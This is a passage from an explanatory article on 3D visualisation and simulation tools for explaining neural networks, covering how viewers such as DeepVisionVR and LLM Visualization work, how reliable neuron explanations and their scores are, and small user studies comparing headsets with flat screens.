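# Visualisation and simulation tools for explaining neural networks, and how reliable their explanations are

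## What is inside a neural network, and what counts as explaining its decision?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many simple calculations, and it learns the details of those calculations from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) notes that no programmer has isolated what all photographs of cats have in common. Networks learn to recognise cats from millions or billions of pictures. Anyone who has a copy of such a network can read every number in it, but usually cannot say why it labelled one photograph a cat and the next a dog.

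Researchers have built many software tools to narrow that gap. Visualisation tools draw a network, or its response to one input, as a 3D scene, a map, a coloured overlay or a diagram of connected parts. Simulation tools change something inside the network or in its input and record the result. How far to trust these tools depends partly on what a network contains and partly on what an explanation is supposed to do.

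### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small formula. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Frontiers for Young Minds (2025), a science journal for children, describes a weight as the strength of the connection between two neurons, which is a fair description, though the strength can be negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the one before it. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, although their activations can be inspected.

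Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and computes a gradient. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight increased slightly. The program then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next example.

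An image network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Many image networks slide small blocks of weights, called filters, across that grid. A filter produces a high activation wherever the patch beneath it resembles a certain pattern, such as an edge. The grid of its activations is called a feature map. Later filters take earlier feature maps as input, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

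Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, the model computes how much each token should draw from each earlier token, and mixes in their numbers in those proportions. After many layers of this, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.

### A network small enough to work by hand

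Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with every bias set to zero:

- h1 = ReLU(first input − second input)
- h2 = ReLU(−first input + 2 × second input)
- output = 3·h1 + 2·h2

With inputs 2 and 1, h1 = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(−2 + 2) = 0, so the output is 3·1 + 2·0 = 3.

We can also work through one step of training. Suppose the right answer was 4 and only the two output weights can change. The network's output was 3, so the error, measured as the squared difference, is 1. The gradient for the weight on h1 is 2 × (3 − 4) × 1 = −2, so the error falls as that weight rises. Raising the weight by a tenth of the gradient's size takes it from 3 to 3.2, which raises the output to 3.2 and reduces the squared error to 0.64. The weight on h2 stays at 2 because h2 contributed nothing to this output, which makes its gradient zero.

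A reader can check all of this by hand and say in words that h1 is active when the first input exceeds the second, and h2 is active when twice the second input exceeds the first. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" to mean that a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. On Lipton's account, size matters more than the type of model, so a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with an enormous number of inputs, despite linear models' reputation for being easy to read.

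The small network has six weights. At one multiplication a second, a network with a billion weights would take the same reader about 32 years to work through, even if the calculation used each weight only once. The bigger problem is that the reader would then have a correct list of a billion multiplications but still no sentence like the ones about h1 and h2.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people who teach the subject understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can compute anything they like about the trained network, but they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the difficulty is in compressing the network into a short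 description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, and as of 2019 researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether a short, accurate description of such a network exists.

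People call a network a "black box" because nobody has a description of its numbers that is short enough to think with, even though every number is open to inspection. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) dismisses one possible "explanation" of a prediction, the full chain of functions that produced it, as useless to a human.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took much the same view in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, says that even a detailed step-by-step account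 of the procedure is not enough.

### Displaying, predicting and giving a reason

A tool meant to explain a network may display the computation, predict what the network will do under new conditions, or give a person a true reason that they can use. People often confuse these, and a tool can do one well and fail at the others. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that the evaluation should match the claim, so each needs its own test.

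Display is the easiest to check, because a tester can run an input through the network and compare the numbers and connections on the screen with those in memory. If they match, the display passes, whether it is a 3D viewer, which draws layers and activations as objects in a scene, or the three-line listing above.

Predicting a network's output for new inputs takes more than a true account of one case. A tool might describe the small network as "a network whose output is large when the first input exceeds the second". That is true for the inputs 2 and 1, where the whole output came through h1. If the second input rises from 1 to 3, a reader of the description would expect an output of zero. But h1 = ReLU(2 − 3) = 0 and h2 = ReLU(−2 + 6) = 4, so the output is 8. The description left out h2, and the original case could not have exposed the omission because h2 contributed nothing to the output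 there.

The test, then, is to write down the prediction, make the change and run the network. A change to the input or to part of the running network is an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes intervention as the standard way to verify claims about a network's internal states, in which researchers change a state and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld value this test because it does not rely on the explanation, so a wrong explanation can fail it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it better.

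A useful explanation of a network's decision must be true of the network and help the person who reads it. The World Economic Forum's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes a network that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous, but does so because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. A heat map, which colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the output, might highlight the lesion, and doctors would find that convincing even though it would be wrong about the network's reason. The correct heat map would highlight the mark and look like a malfunction.

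Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reasoned. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation of the correct decision in the skin example could therefore still be wrong.

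A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that it need not enable a person to predict the model's outputs. Only an experiment with people can show whether it does, and that experiment needs a comparison group or a measurement taken before people see the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict a network's decisions. In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples of the network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted again. Some students worked with film reviews, which the network classified as positive or negative. Others worked with census-style records, which it classified by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal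 balanced the cases by whether the network was right, so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

Across both versions of the test, students without explanations correctly predicted the network's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records. LIME, a method that approximates the network's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on income records by about 11 percentage points, give or take 9. On reviews it raised accuracy by 1 point, give or take nearly 10, which is no evidence that it helped. The students also rated the quality of the explanations, but their ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped, so asking users whether they like an explanation tool may be a poor way to judge it.

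### What "simulation" can mean

Researchers use the word for quite different activities. One is rerunning the network under changed conditions. In the small network with inputs 2 and 1, setting h1 to zero drops the output from 3 to 0, while setting h2 to zero changes nothing. This is an ablation, an intervention that removes a part. With inputs 2 and 3, removing h2 instead drops the output from 8 to 0, and removing h1 changes nothing. An ablation therefore shows what a part contributed on the inputs tested.

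Simulation can also mean rendering an artificial world. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator that produces realistic pictures of 3D objects and varies their pose, background or texture, so that users can find out which changes make an image network fail. The simulator only supplies the pictures, and the network runs as usual.

In the remaining use, one model predicts another model's activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this in 2023 to all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4, a much larger model, received five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron had been most active, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. The score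 is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI conceded that the vast majority scored poorly.

This kind of simulation does not require changing how the network under study runs, but it can be combined with an intervention. One scoring method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measures how much the final output changes.

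People can also do the predicting. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's "forward simulation", a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. This is looser than Lipton's simulatability, because the person may use any shortcut that works.

### What a success rate has to state

A success rate is the share of trials in which a tool gives an answer known to be right. On its own the figure is close to meaningless. Suppose a tool names the cause of a network's mistakes correctly in 80% of trials. If every trial offers two equally likely causes, a coin would get 50%. With ten causes, random choice would get 10%, and 80% would be remarkable. If one cause accounts for nine mistakes in ten, always naming that cause would score 90% and beat the tool. So the figure needs its task and its chance level beside it. (A correlation of 0.8, like those in OpenAI's study, is not a success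 rate, and does not mean that 80% of the predictions were right.)

The chance level can be much higher than it appears. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of the internal parts of language models. In these tests, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen gave matching and non-matching passages equal weight, so random guessing would score 0.5. The language models scored 0.838, which seems respectable.

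A rule that only counted the marks, without using the description or the passage, scored 0.969. The software that prepared the tests had put more marks on the non-matching passages, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 on the matching ones. Chen had given this rule a large advantage by building in the number of marks a non-matching passage carries. But a cruder rule without that information scored 0.902 on a new set of 500 cases, where the language models scored 0.844.

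OpenAI's scoring data had a comparable leak. On 400 of its neurons, a rule that used only the order of the excerpts in the file achieved a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. The descriptions can still have predictive value. When Chen cut passages at random points to remove the positional clue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average given the right description, and at 0.013 given a shuffled one. Chen also did not show that published rankings were wrong. But the level of a score is evidence about a description only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that doesn't use the description.

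Chen's tests at least have known answers, because anyone can look up where a part of the network was active. There is usually no known answer to why a network made a decision, and *ALMANACS* (2023) gives this as the reason faithfulness is hard to test. Yilun Zhou, an MIT researcher quoted in the World Economic Forum article, calls the attempt circular, because checking an explanation would mean comparing it with the model's real workings, which the user didn't know in the first place. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems.

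Researchers can avoid this circularity by training a known flaw or habit into a network and counting how often a tool finds it. This gives them a known answer to check the tool against, but only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

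## How does software turn a network into a three-dimensional scene?

A 3D viewer lets the user move through a scene that represents a network, on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset, and see what each layer produced for a given input. The software builds the scene by copying activations out of a running network, turning them into coloured surfaces, arranging the surfaces in space and linking them. Whenever the user changes the input, the software fetches new activations and redraws the scene.

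Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz built DeepVisionVR to show image networks too large for earlier virtual-reality tools, and they describe each of these steps for it in *A walk in the black-box* (2022). The viewer consists of two programs. A server runs the network in PyTorch, a Python library for building and training networks. A client, built with the game engine Unity, draws the scene and responds to the headset and hand controllers. The client requests data from the server over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, so the two programs can run on separate computers. Linse and colleagues recommend using two computers for large networks because it divides the memory and computation between them.

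### Copying the activations

A program that runs a network normally returns the final output and discards the intermediate numbers. DeepVisionVR copies these numbers for the viewer using a component called a TrackerModule, which a programmer inserts after each layer or operation that the scene should show. The TrackerModule is a variant of PyTorch's Identity module, which outputs exactly what it receives, so adding trackers doesn't change the network's output, and researchers can leave them in during training.

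Where the programmer puts the trackers determines what the scene can contain. In the small network from the previous section, inputs of 2 and 3 give h1 = ReLU(−1) = 0. A tracker placed after the ReLU records 0, and one placed before it records −1. Both numbers are correct, but a scene built only from the 0 cannot show how far h1 was from becoming active.

TensorSpace.js, a library for drawing networks in a web browser, gets the same numbers another way. Its co-author Zhu explains in *Introducing TensorSpace.js* that the developer first converts a trained network into a version that outputs the results of its inner layers along with the final answer. DeepVisionVR avoids this conversion by reading the network's structure from the Python code that researchers use to train and test it.

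### Drawing a feature map with two triangles

DeepVisionVR treats each feature map as a texture, an image stretched over a surface. A small program on the graphics card colours negative activations blue, zero black and positive activations white. It skips lighting and shadows, which would take time to compute.

The surface under the texture is a flat rectangle, which a graphics card draws as two triangles. With the texture, those two triangles can show all 12,544 activations in a 112 × 112 feature map. Drawing each activation as its own cube would take 12 triangles per cube, or 150,528 in all. Linse and colleagues wanted to display tens of thousands of feature maps at once, and with this design the number of triangles was no longer a concern.

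They also saved work by showing distant feature maps in less detail. The graphics card keeps smaller copies of each texture, called mipmaps, and uses a smaller copy when the surface is far away. Each copy usually has half the width and height of the one before, and each of its values is the average of a 2 × 2 block in that previous copy. If one activation in a 4 × 4 block is 16 and the other fifteen are zero, two such steps reduce the block to a single value of 1. A user who surveys the whole network from a distance could therefore miss a small, strong response that is obvious close up.

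At close range, the colours also leave out the absolute size of an activation, so a bright patch in one layer may stand for a much larger number than an equally bright patch in another. To compensate, DeepVisionVR shows a chart of the layer's activations beside each panel, and a second chart of the weights if the layer has any.

Linse and colleagues used these optimisations, and drew the views for both eyes in a single pass, to display every layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, in virtual reality. The display ran on an NVIDIA GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

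### Placing the layers and drawing the links

For each tracker, the programmer also specifies which trackers come before it, and the client uses these links to place the layers automatically. Each layer is an upright panel that holds its feature maps. Lines on the floor show which panels feed which, and each line is labelled with the operation between them.

Earlier virtual-reality viewers could not show networks that split and rejoin, such as ResNet50. ResNet50 consists largely of blocks in which the numbers take two routes. One route applies several convolutions, the filter-sliding operation described earlier, and the other usually carries the numbers past them unchanged. The block then adds the two results. DeepVisionVR draws the routes side by side and joins them at the sum, so a user can see that some information skips a set of filters.

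The lines on the floor connect whole layers, and each one may stand for thousands or millions of weights. Harley (2015), in *An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to show individual neurons and the links between them, which most viewers don't do because there are too many links. One of Harley's two networks has fully connected layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 nodes, which makes 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 links in a network that only recognises handwritten digits. Drawn together, that many links fill the space between layers with a solid mass.

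Harley's solution was to hide the links until the user points at a node, then show only those that lead into it. Pointing at one of the 100 nodes in the third layer brings up 300 links. Clicking on a node shows its numerical inputs, its output and the calculation that connects them. Users see these details only for the nodes they think to select.

### Changing the input and redrawing

In DeepVisionVR, the user picks up a photograph with a handheld tool and places it on a canvas at the front of the network. The server runs the network on the photograph. The client then replaces the textures on the panels without moving them and updates the network's classification, which appears above the canvas.

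Harley's viewer has a drawing pad instead. A user who gradually turns a 1 into a 2 can watch the activation for "1" fall in the top layer while the activation for "2" rises. *Immersive Neural Network Exploration* (2023) added similarly fine control to DeepVisionVR, letting users alter individual pixels from inside the scene and see how the result changes. It also added several heat-map methods and a tool that looks for tiny changes to the photograph that mislead the network.

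Interventions like these let users test an explanation as well as look at a display. A user who believes that the network recognises a 7 by its horizontal bar can erase the bar and see whether the answer changes. However, the viewers do not require users to write down their predictions first, and users can easily explain almost any change in a colourful scene after seeing it.

### What DeepVisionVR's pictures suggested about memorised images

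Linse and colleagues used their viewer to study how networks memorise. A network can learn the correct labels of its training photographs without learning much that helps it label new ones. This is usually measured by test accuracy, the share of photographs not seen in training that the network labels correctly. They trained CovidResNet, a residual network originally designed to detect COVID-19 in lung scans, on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They used three training methods, chosen to produce networks that would differ in how well they handled new photographs. The three networks reached test accuracies of 78%, 1% and 42%. Picking one of 101 categories at random would be right about 1% of the time, so what the second network had learned did not help it label new photographs.

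Linse and colleagues then compared the networks through feature visualisation, which generates images that make a chosen channel respond strongly. From these images, they concluded that poor generalisation is associated with sensitivity to particular arrangements of neighbouring pixels and with high-frequency features, which are fine patterns whose brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Both could help a network memorise its training photographs. Two photographs of chairs may share an overall shape but differ in fine texture, so a network that relied on texture could tell them apart while learning little about chairs.

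Their abstract presents this as a finding about what drives poor generalisation, whereas their introduction calls it a hypothesis that the pictures support. The introduction's wording fits the evidence better, because the three networks differed in both accuracy and pictures, but Linse and colleagues did not test their interpretation by intervention. They could have blurred the training photographs slightly, to remove fine patterns but keep overall shapes, then checked whether the memorising network lost its correct answers sooner than the 78% network did. DeepVisionVR lets the user feed a generated image back into the network to see whether it activates the chosen channel, but this does not show whether the network relied on such patterns when it labelled real photographs.

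It is also hard to say what the third dimension contributed. The generated images are flat, and a user can export them from the scene and compare them on an ordinary monitor. The viewer made it convenient to produce images for many layers and track where each came from, but the argument about memorisation would be the same with images from a 2D tool.

### From digit recognisers to language models

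Three-dimensional drawings of neural networks predate the networks that now get the most attention. Harley mentions the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, an early research program that drew networks as coloured nodes and links in two or three dimensions and took some expertise to use. Harley's own viewer, aimed at students, ran in a web browser and showed a working network that classified images of digits with 99% accuracy.

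TensorSpace.js followed in 2018 and let developers build browser viewers for their own networks. It draws layers as blocks, some of which the user can click to see more detail. InfoQ's *TensorSpace.js Delivers Neural Network 3D Visualization Framework* (2018) listed ResNet-50 among the tool's demonstrations. DeepVisionVR, which came four years later, went further by drawing every layer of such a network in virtual reality.

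Other researchers had meanwhile moved to headsets and game engines. *Visualization and Exploration of Deep Learning Networks in 3D and Virtual Reality* (Schreiber and Bock, 2019) presents a viewer with several levels of detail, built with the Unreal Engine. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (VanHorn, Zinn and Cobanoglu, 2019) describes software that lets users build a network by picking up layers with their hands and placing them in a row. The software then trains the network and reports its accuracy. *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts* (Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen, 2020) returns to showing individual nodes and links, on the theory that a full diagram could be useful to specialists as well as students. *Caffe2Unity* (Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter, 2021) lets users walk through AlexNet, an influential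 image network, along a series of flat panels, a design that Linse and colleagues adopted.

No standard has emerged for these tools. *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter, 2023) reviewed 18 studies and found that Unity was a common engine but no approach worked for every purpose. Recurring problems included large networks, limited headset resolution, motion sickness and the mental effort of following a complicated scene.

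The best-known viewer for language models is LLM Visualization, a web page that needs no headset. The software engineer Brendan Bycroft released it in December 2023. It draws a small GPT-style network, the type behind ChatGPT, as blocks of tiny cells, each representing one number. Blue cells are weights, which stay fixed while the network runs, and green cells are values the network computes from the input. The network, nano-gpt, has only about 85,000 weights. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes its one task, which is to put six letters into alphabetical order. For example, it should turn C B A B B C into A B B B C C.

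An animated walkthrough follows the letters through the network, from the column of values that stands for each letter to the probabilities for the next one. Bycroft advertises the page as showing the algorithm "down to every add & multiply", and users can hover over a cell to see where its value came from. This is close to Lipton's idea of a model that a person can step through by hand, except that the software does the arithmetic. But when releasing the page, Bycroft warned that it would not help much with understanding what each layer does.

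Newer tools show larger language models in the browser, but often show less of them. LLM-Visualized, summarised in AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026), draws GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, using real activations from a run of the network. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) covers more recent models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, but plays back stored results from selected prompts. It therefore works on an ordinary computer, but users are limited to those prompts. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) runs live, using small, fully connected networks. It shows the weights changing during training, along with a continually updated equation for each neuron.

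### When there is too much to draw

Bycroft's page shows how far these methods are from showing the largest networks in full. It draws bigger models beside nano-gpt at the same scale, but only as outlines, without working numbers inside. According to *GPT Visualizations*, a blog post about the page, GPT-3 has about 2 million times as many weights as nano-gpt, and nano-gpt is barely visible beside it.

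*LLM Brainscan*, a museum-style exhibit by the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, shows a language model in training on an 8K display, with one pixel for every weight. The display's 7,680 × 4,320 pixels limit the network to about 33 million weights, so its makers gave it roughly 30 million. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need about 5,300 such displays, and a model with a trillion weights would need about 30,000.

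A complete picture can also miss what matters, and more screens would not solve this. The network in the exhibit starts the week with random weights and blank output, and ends it producing fluent prose. According to its makers, visible structure appears in the weights within the first day and then changes little, while the text keeps improving all week. The display shows every weight, so it must include whatever makes the later text better, but visitors can hardly see the improvement except in the text strip at the bottom.

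Software can now copy more numbers out of a network than anyone could look through, so copying is no longer the main obstacle. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company, which specialises in studying the insides of networks, collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. Even the 10,000 feature maps in a DeepVisionVR scene, which cover a single photograph, would take nearly three hours to view at one second each, and the software does not indicate which of them affected the answer.

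Some designers deal with this by choosing what to leave out. VanHorn and colleagues argued that existing 3D viewers overloaded non-specialists, so their scene shows one feature map on each layer, with a panel of 12 for the layer the user last touched. It shows no activations for the fully connected layers near the output, because these have no natural spatial form. Omitting them is a reasonable way to keep the scene readable, but those layers turn the earlier feature maps into a decision, so a user who wants to know why the network chose one label over another would need to see them.

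*LensLapse* (2026) selects different data and shows it in a flat grid instead of a 3D scene. It uses the logit lens, which applies a language model's final read-out step to the activations of earlier layers, to find which token each layer would favour if the network stopped there. Users can follow the grid across up to 38 saved stages of training. The grid leaves out nearly all of the network's numbers, but each cell contains a word or part of a word, which is easier to interpret than a coloured pixel.

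### What a position in the scene means

Most parts of a neural network have no position in space, so a 3D viewer has to assign them one. Some of these positions follow from the computation. An activation at the top left of a feature map comes from the top left of the photograph, and a line from one layer to another means that the second uses the first's output. The designer or the software chooses the distance between layers, their size and the order of the feature maps on a panel. In DeepVisionVR, users can also move and resize the layers, which has no effect on the network.

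The order of neurons within a layer carries no meaning. In the small network from the previous section, the output is 3·h1 + 2·h2. If a viewer drew h2 on the left and h1 on the right, with each neuron keeping its own weights, the output would be the same for every input. The order of filters in a layer of an image network is also arbitrary, so neighbouring feature maps on a panel need not have anything in common. A bright cluster of maps in one corner may simply result from how the filters were numbered.

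The same goes for a language model's attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own set of attention proportions. Parhar's *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* stacks the heads on the vertical axis and uses the two horizontal axes for the tokens. The block shows real attention values and the real order of the tokens, but a head's height in the stack reflects only its number.

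Links can mislead in a similar way. *AXON*, by 09Catho, presents a viewer that shows GPT-2's internal activity as a glowing 3D graph while the model writes. For each token, the software takes the activations at one layer and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It draws the strongest features as nodes, with labels from Neuronpedia, and a layout program pushes and pulls the nodes into position. The project page calls the result "a literal map of what the model is 'thinking' right now".

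A link in this graph means only that two features were active for the same token. If the software shows 15 features for a token, it links every pair, producing 105 links. All 15 features come from the same layer at the same moment, so none can have caused another at that step. The graph closely resembles a wiring diagram, and a reader who takes it for one would infer 105 connections in the network that the software never tested for.

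## Do people understand a network better in three dimensions?

People tend to enjoy 3D viewers and spend longer with them, but the few experiments that compare them with flat screens give little sign that 3D viewers improve people's understanding of neural networks. The experiments are small and measured different things. A person can enjoy a lesson about networks without learning much, or learn how networks work in general without being able to explain why a particular network gave a particular answer.

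Designers of 3D viewers have plausible reasons to expect better understanding. A headset display surrounds the user, so it has room for many more layers than a monitor. The user can see the whole network from a distance, then walk up to a layer to see its details. Some designers also cite embodied cognition, the theory that people grasp abstract ideas partly through physical action. By that theory, turning towards a layer and pointing at its neurons should help a learner more than clicking on them.

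### One lesson, on a headset or a laptop

In the most direct comparison, Magana, Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University taught 56 people how a network recognises handwritten digits. Twenty-nine of them wore a Meta Quest 3 headset, which showed the layers as upright panels in a ring on the real desk in front of them. They used a controller as a laser pointer to inspect neurons and draw digits for the network to classify. The other 27 took the same lesson on a laptop, with flat graphics and a mouse.

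| Average result | Headset | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before the lesson (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers during the lesson (out of 6) | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Time spent on the lesson | 724 seconds | 579 seconds |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Willingness to recommend it (out of 10) | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Ease of use (out of 100) | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The headset group liked the lesson more and was more willing to recommend it. Neither version was especially easy to use, since 68 is about average on that scale. Scores during the lesson were nearly the same, but they varied more with the headset (1 to 6) than on the laptop (3 to 6).

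Magana and colleagues don't report a significance test for the lesson scores, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the difference. The laptop group was ahead by 0.2 of a question, give or take about 0.5, so the headset's effect may have been anywhere from a gain of a third of a question to a loss of three-quarters of one. This makes a large benefit from the headset unlikely but can't rule out a small one. The researchers had calculated that they needed 64 people for a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which here is about half a question. Reliably detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 800 people.

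Differences between the two groups could also have affected the scores. Graduate students made up 63% of the laptop group but only 31% of the headset group, and the paper does not mention random assignment. If graduate students find such questions easier, the comparison may hide a benefit of the headset. However, the two groups scored about the same on the questions before the lesson.

Magana and colleagues treat the extra time as a measure of engagement, but it could have other causes. In *Spatial Exploration Behavior in XR Learning*, a follow-up on the same 56 people, Gu, Zhang and colleagues confirm that the difference was statistically significant, but note that some of it could come from the effort of operating a headset. The headset group may also simply have worked more slowly. When everyone answered the pre-lesson questions on a tablet, before anyone put on a headset, this group already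 took about twice as long, 69 seconds against 33. Magana and colleagues suggest that the group knew less about neural networks, yet slightly more of its members had said they were familiar with them.

Gu and colleagues also measured how far people moved. Headset users swept the laser pointer over an average of 132 metres, while laptop users moved the mouse cursor 9.5 metres. The headset users also turned their heads through the equivalent of 27 full circles in about 12 minutes. This wide gap had no visible effect on the scores, which suggests that physical action alone is not enough to improve understanding. But much of the movement was needed just to use a display that wrapped 240 degrees around the learner. As Gu and colleagues point out, a learner who is lost may also move as much as one who is exploring with a purpose.

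### What the six questions measured

Participants answered the six multiple-choice questions during the lesson, which lasted roughly 15 minutes. The researchers did not test them again later, so the scores don't measure how much they remembered. The scores also don't measure improvement, because the questions asked before the lesson were different. Participants answered about 80% of the earlier questions correctly, which suggests that many of them already knew most of the basics.

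A companion paper, *Students' Conceptual Explanations of Neural Networks Enabled by Extended Reality Learning* (Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives the results for each question, but only for the 29 headset users. Of these, 27 knew what weights represent, 27 knew what ReLU does to a negative input, and 27 knew the purpose of softmax, the step that turns a network's final numbers into probabilities. Twenty-four knew what ReLU introduces into a network. A learner could pick up these textbook facts from a paragraph of text without looking at the 3D scene.

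The students did much worse on the remaining two questions, which were about the network in front of them. Only 12 of the 29 gave the correct number of input neurons, which is one for each pixel of the image. Five correctly identified which of four stored digits, 0, 1, 3 or 8, the network was least confident about. Random guessing would produce about seven correct answers, so the group did no better than chance.

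That last question is the only one of the six about how the network responded to particular inputs, which a viewer is supposed to show. Almost everyone knew what softmax was for, but few could use its output to compare four cases. Confusing wording or figures that were hard to read in the headset could explain the wrong answers as easily as poor understanding. Without the laptop group's answers to the same question, we also can't tell whether the third dimension played a part. Still, the average of 4.2 out of 6 overstates how much these students could read from the scene.

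### Judging a network's accuracy from a cloud of points

A headset gives each eye its own view, lets the user move around, and usually shows a 3D drawing instead of a flat one. Yang, Tompkin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes in their 2022 paper, *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*. They recruited 32 people who had studied machine learning or used it in their research.

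Each participant looked at scatterplots of a network's last hidden layer. Each dot stood for one test example, and its colour showed the correct category. A program had placed the dots so that examples with similar activations were usually close together. The network was probably telling the categories apart if the colours formed separate clumps, and probably making many mistakes if they were mixed. Participants studied each plot for up to a minute, then estimated the percentage of examples the network had classified correctly.

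Yang and colleagues varied the device, the number of dimensions, the shading, and whether the participant could move the plot or move around it. They analysed 3,320 estimates. The table gives the average effect of each change and the range that, under their statistical model, has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

| Change | Effect on error | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Headset instead of monitor | −1% (−14% to +13%) | +45% (+28% to +65%) |
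| Movable view instead of fixed | −13% (−19% to −6%) | +80% (+63% to +102%) |
| Three dimensions instead of two | +11% (−4% to +28%) | +12% (+3% to +24%) |
| More elaborate shading | −3% (−9% to +4%) | +1% (−4% to +6%) |

The headset made people slower but on average no more accurate. Letting people move the view was the only change that clearly reduced errors, and it nearly doubled the time they took. It cut errors by 13%, which is only about one percentage point, because errors were mostly between 5 and 13 points in the conditions that Yang and colleagues discuss in detail. The benefit did not seem to depend on the device, since people who turned the plot with a mouse gained about as much as those who walked around it in a headset.

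The third dimension probably made estimates slightly worse, although the range also allows for a small improvement. The evidence is limited despite the number of estimates, because only 2 of the 26 combinations that each person saw were flat. Those flat plots could not be moved, so the measured benefit of movement applies only to 3D plots. Combining the average effects gives a movable 3D plot an error 1.11 × 0.87 = 0.97 times that of a fixed flat plot, and a reading time 1.12 × 1.80 = 2.0 times as long. This calculation is rough because the effects interact, but it suggests that movement mostly made up for the difficulty of reading points in depth.

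Twelve of the 32 participants said virtual reality was helpful or entertaining, and 12 said it was distracting or uncomfortable.

This task has the strength of a known right answer, although a computer can find it without a scatterplot by counting the correct classifications. Yang and colleagues chose the task because it let them measure how well people read scatterplots, which researchers also use to look for mislabelled examples and hidden groupings. The task does not show why the network put any one example in the wrong category.

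### Tracing links in other kinds of network

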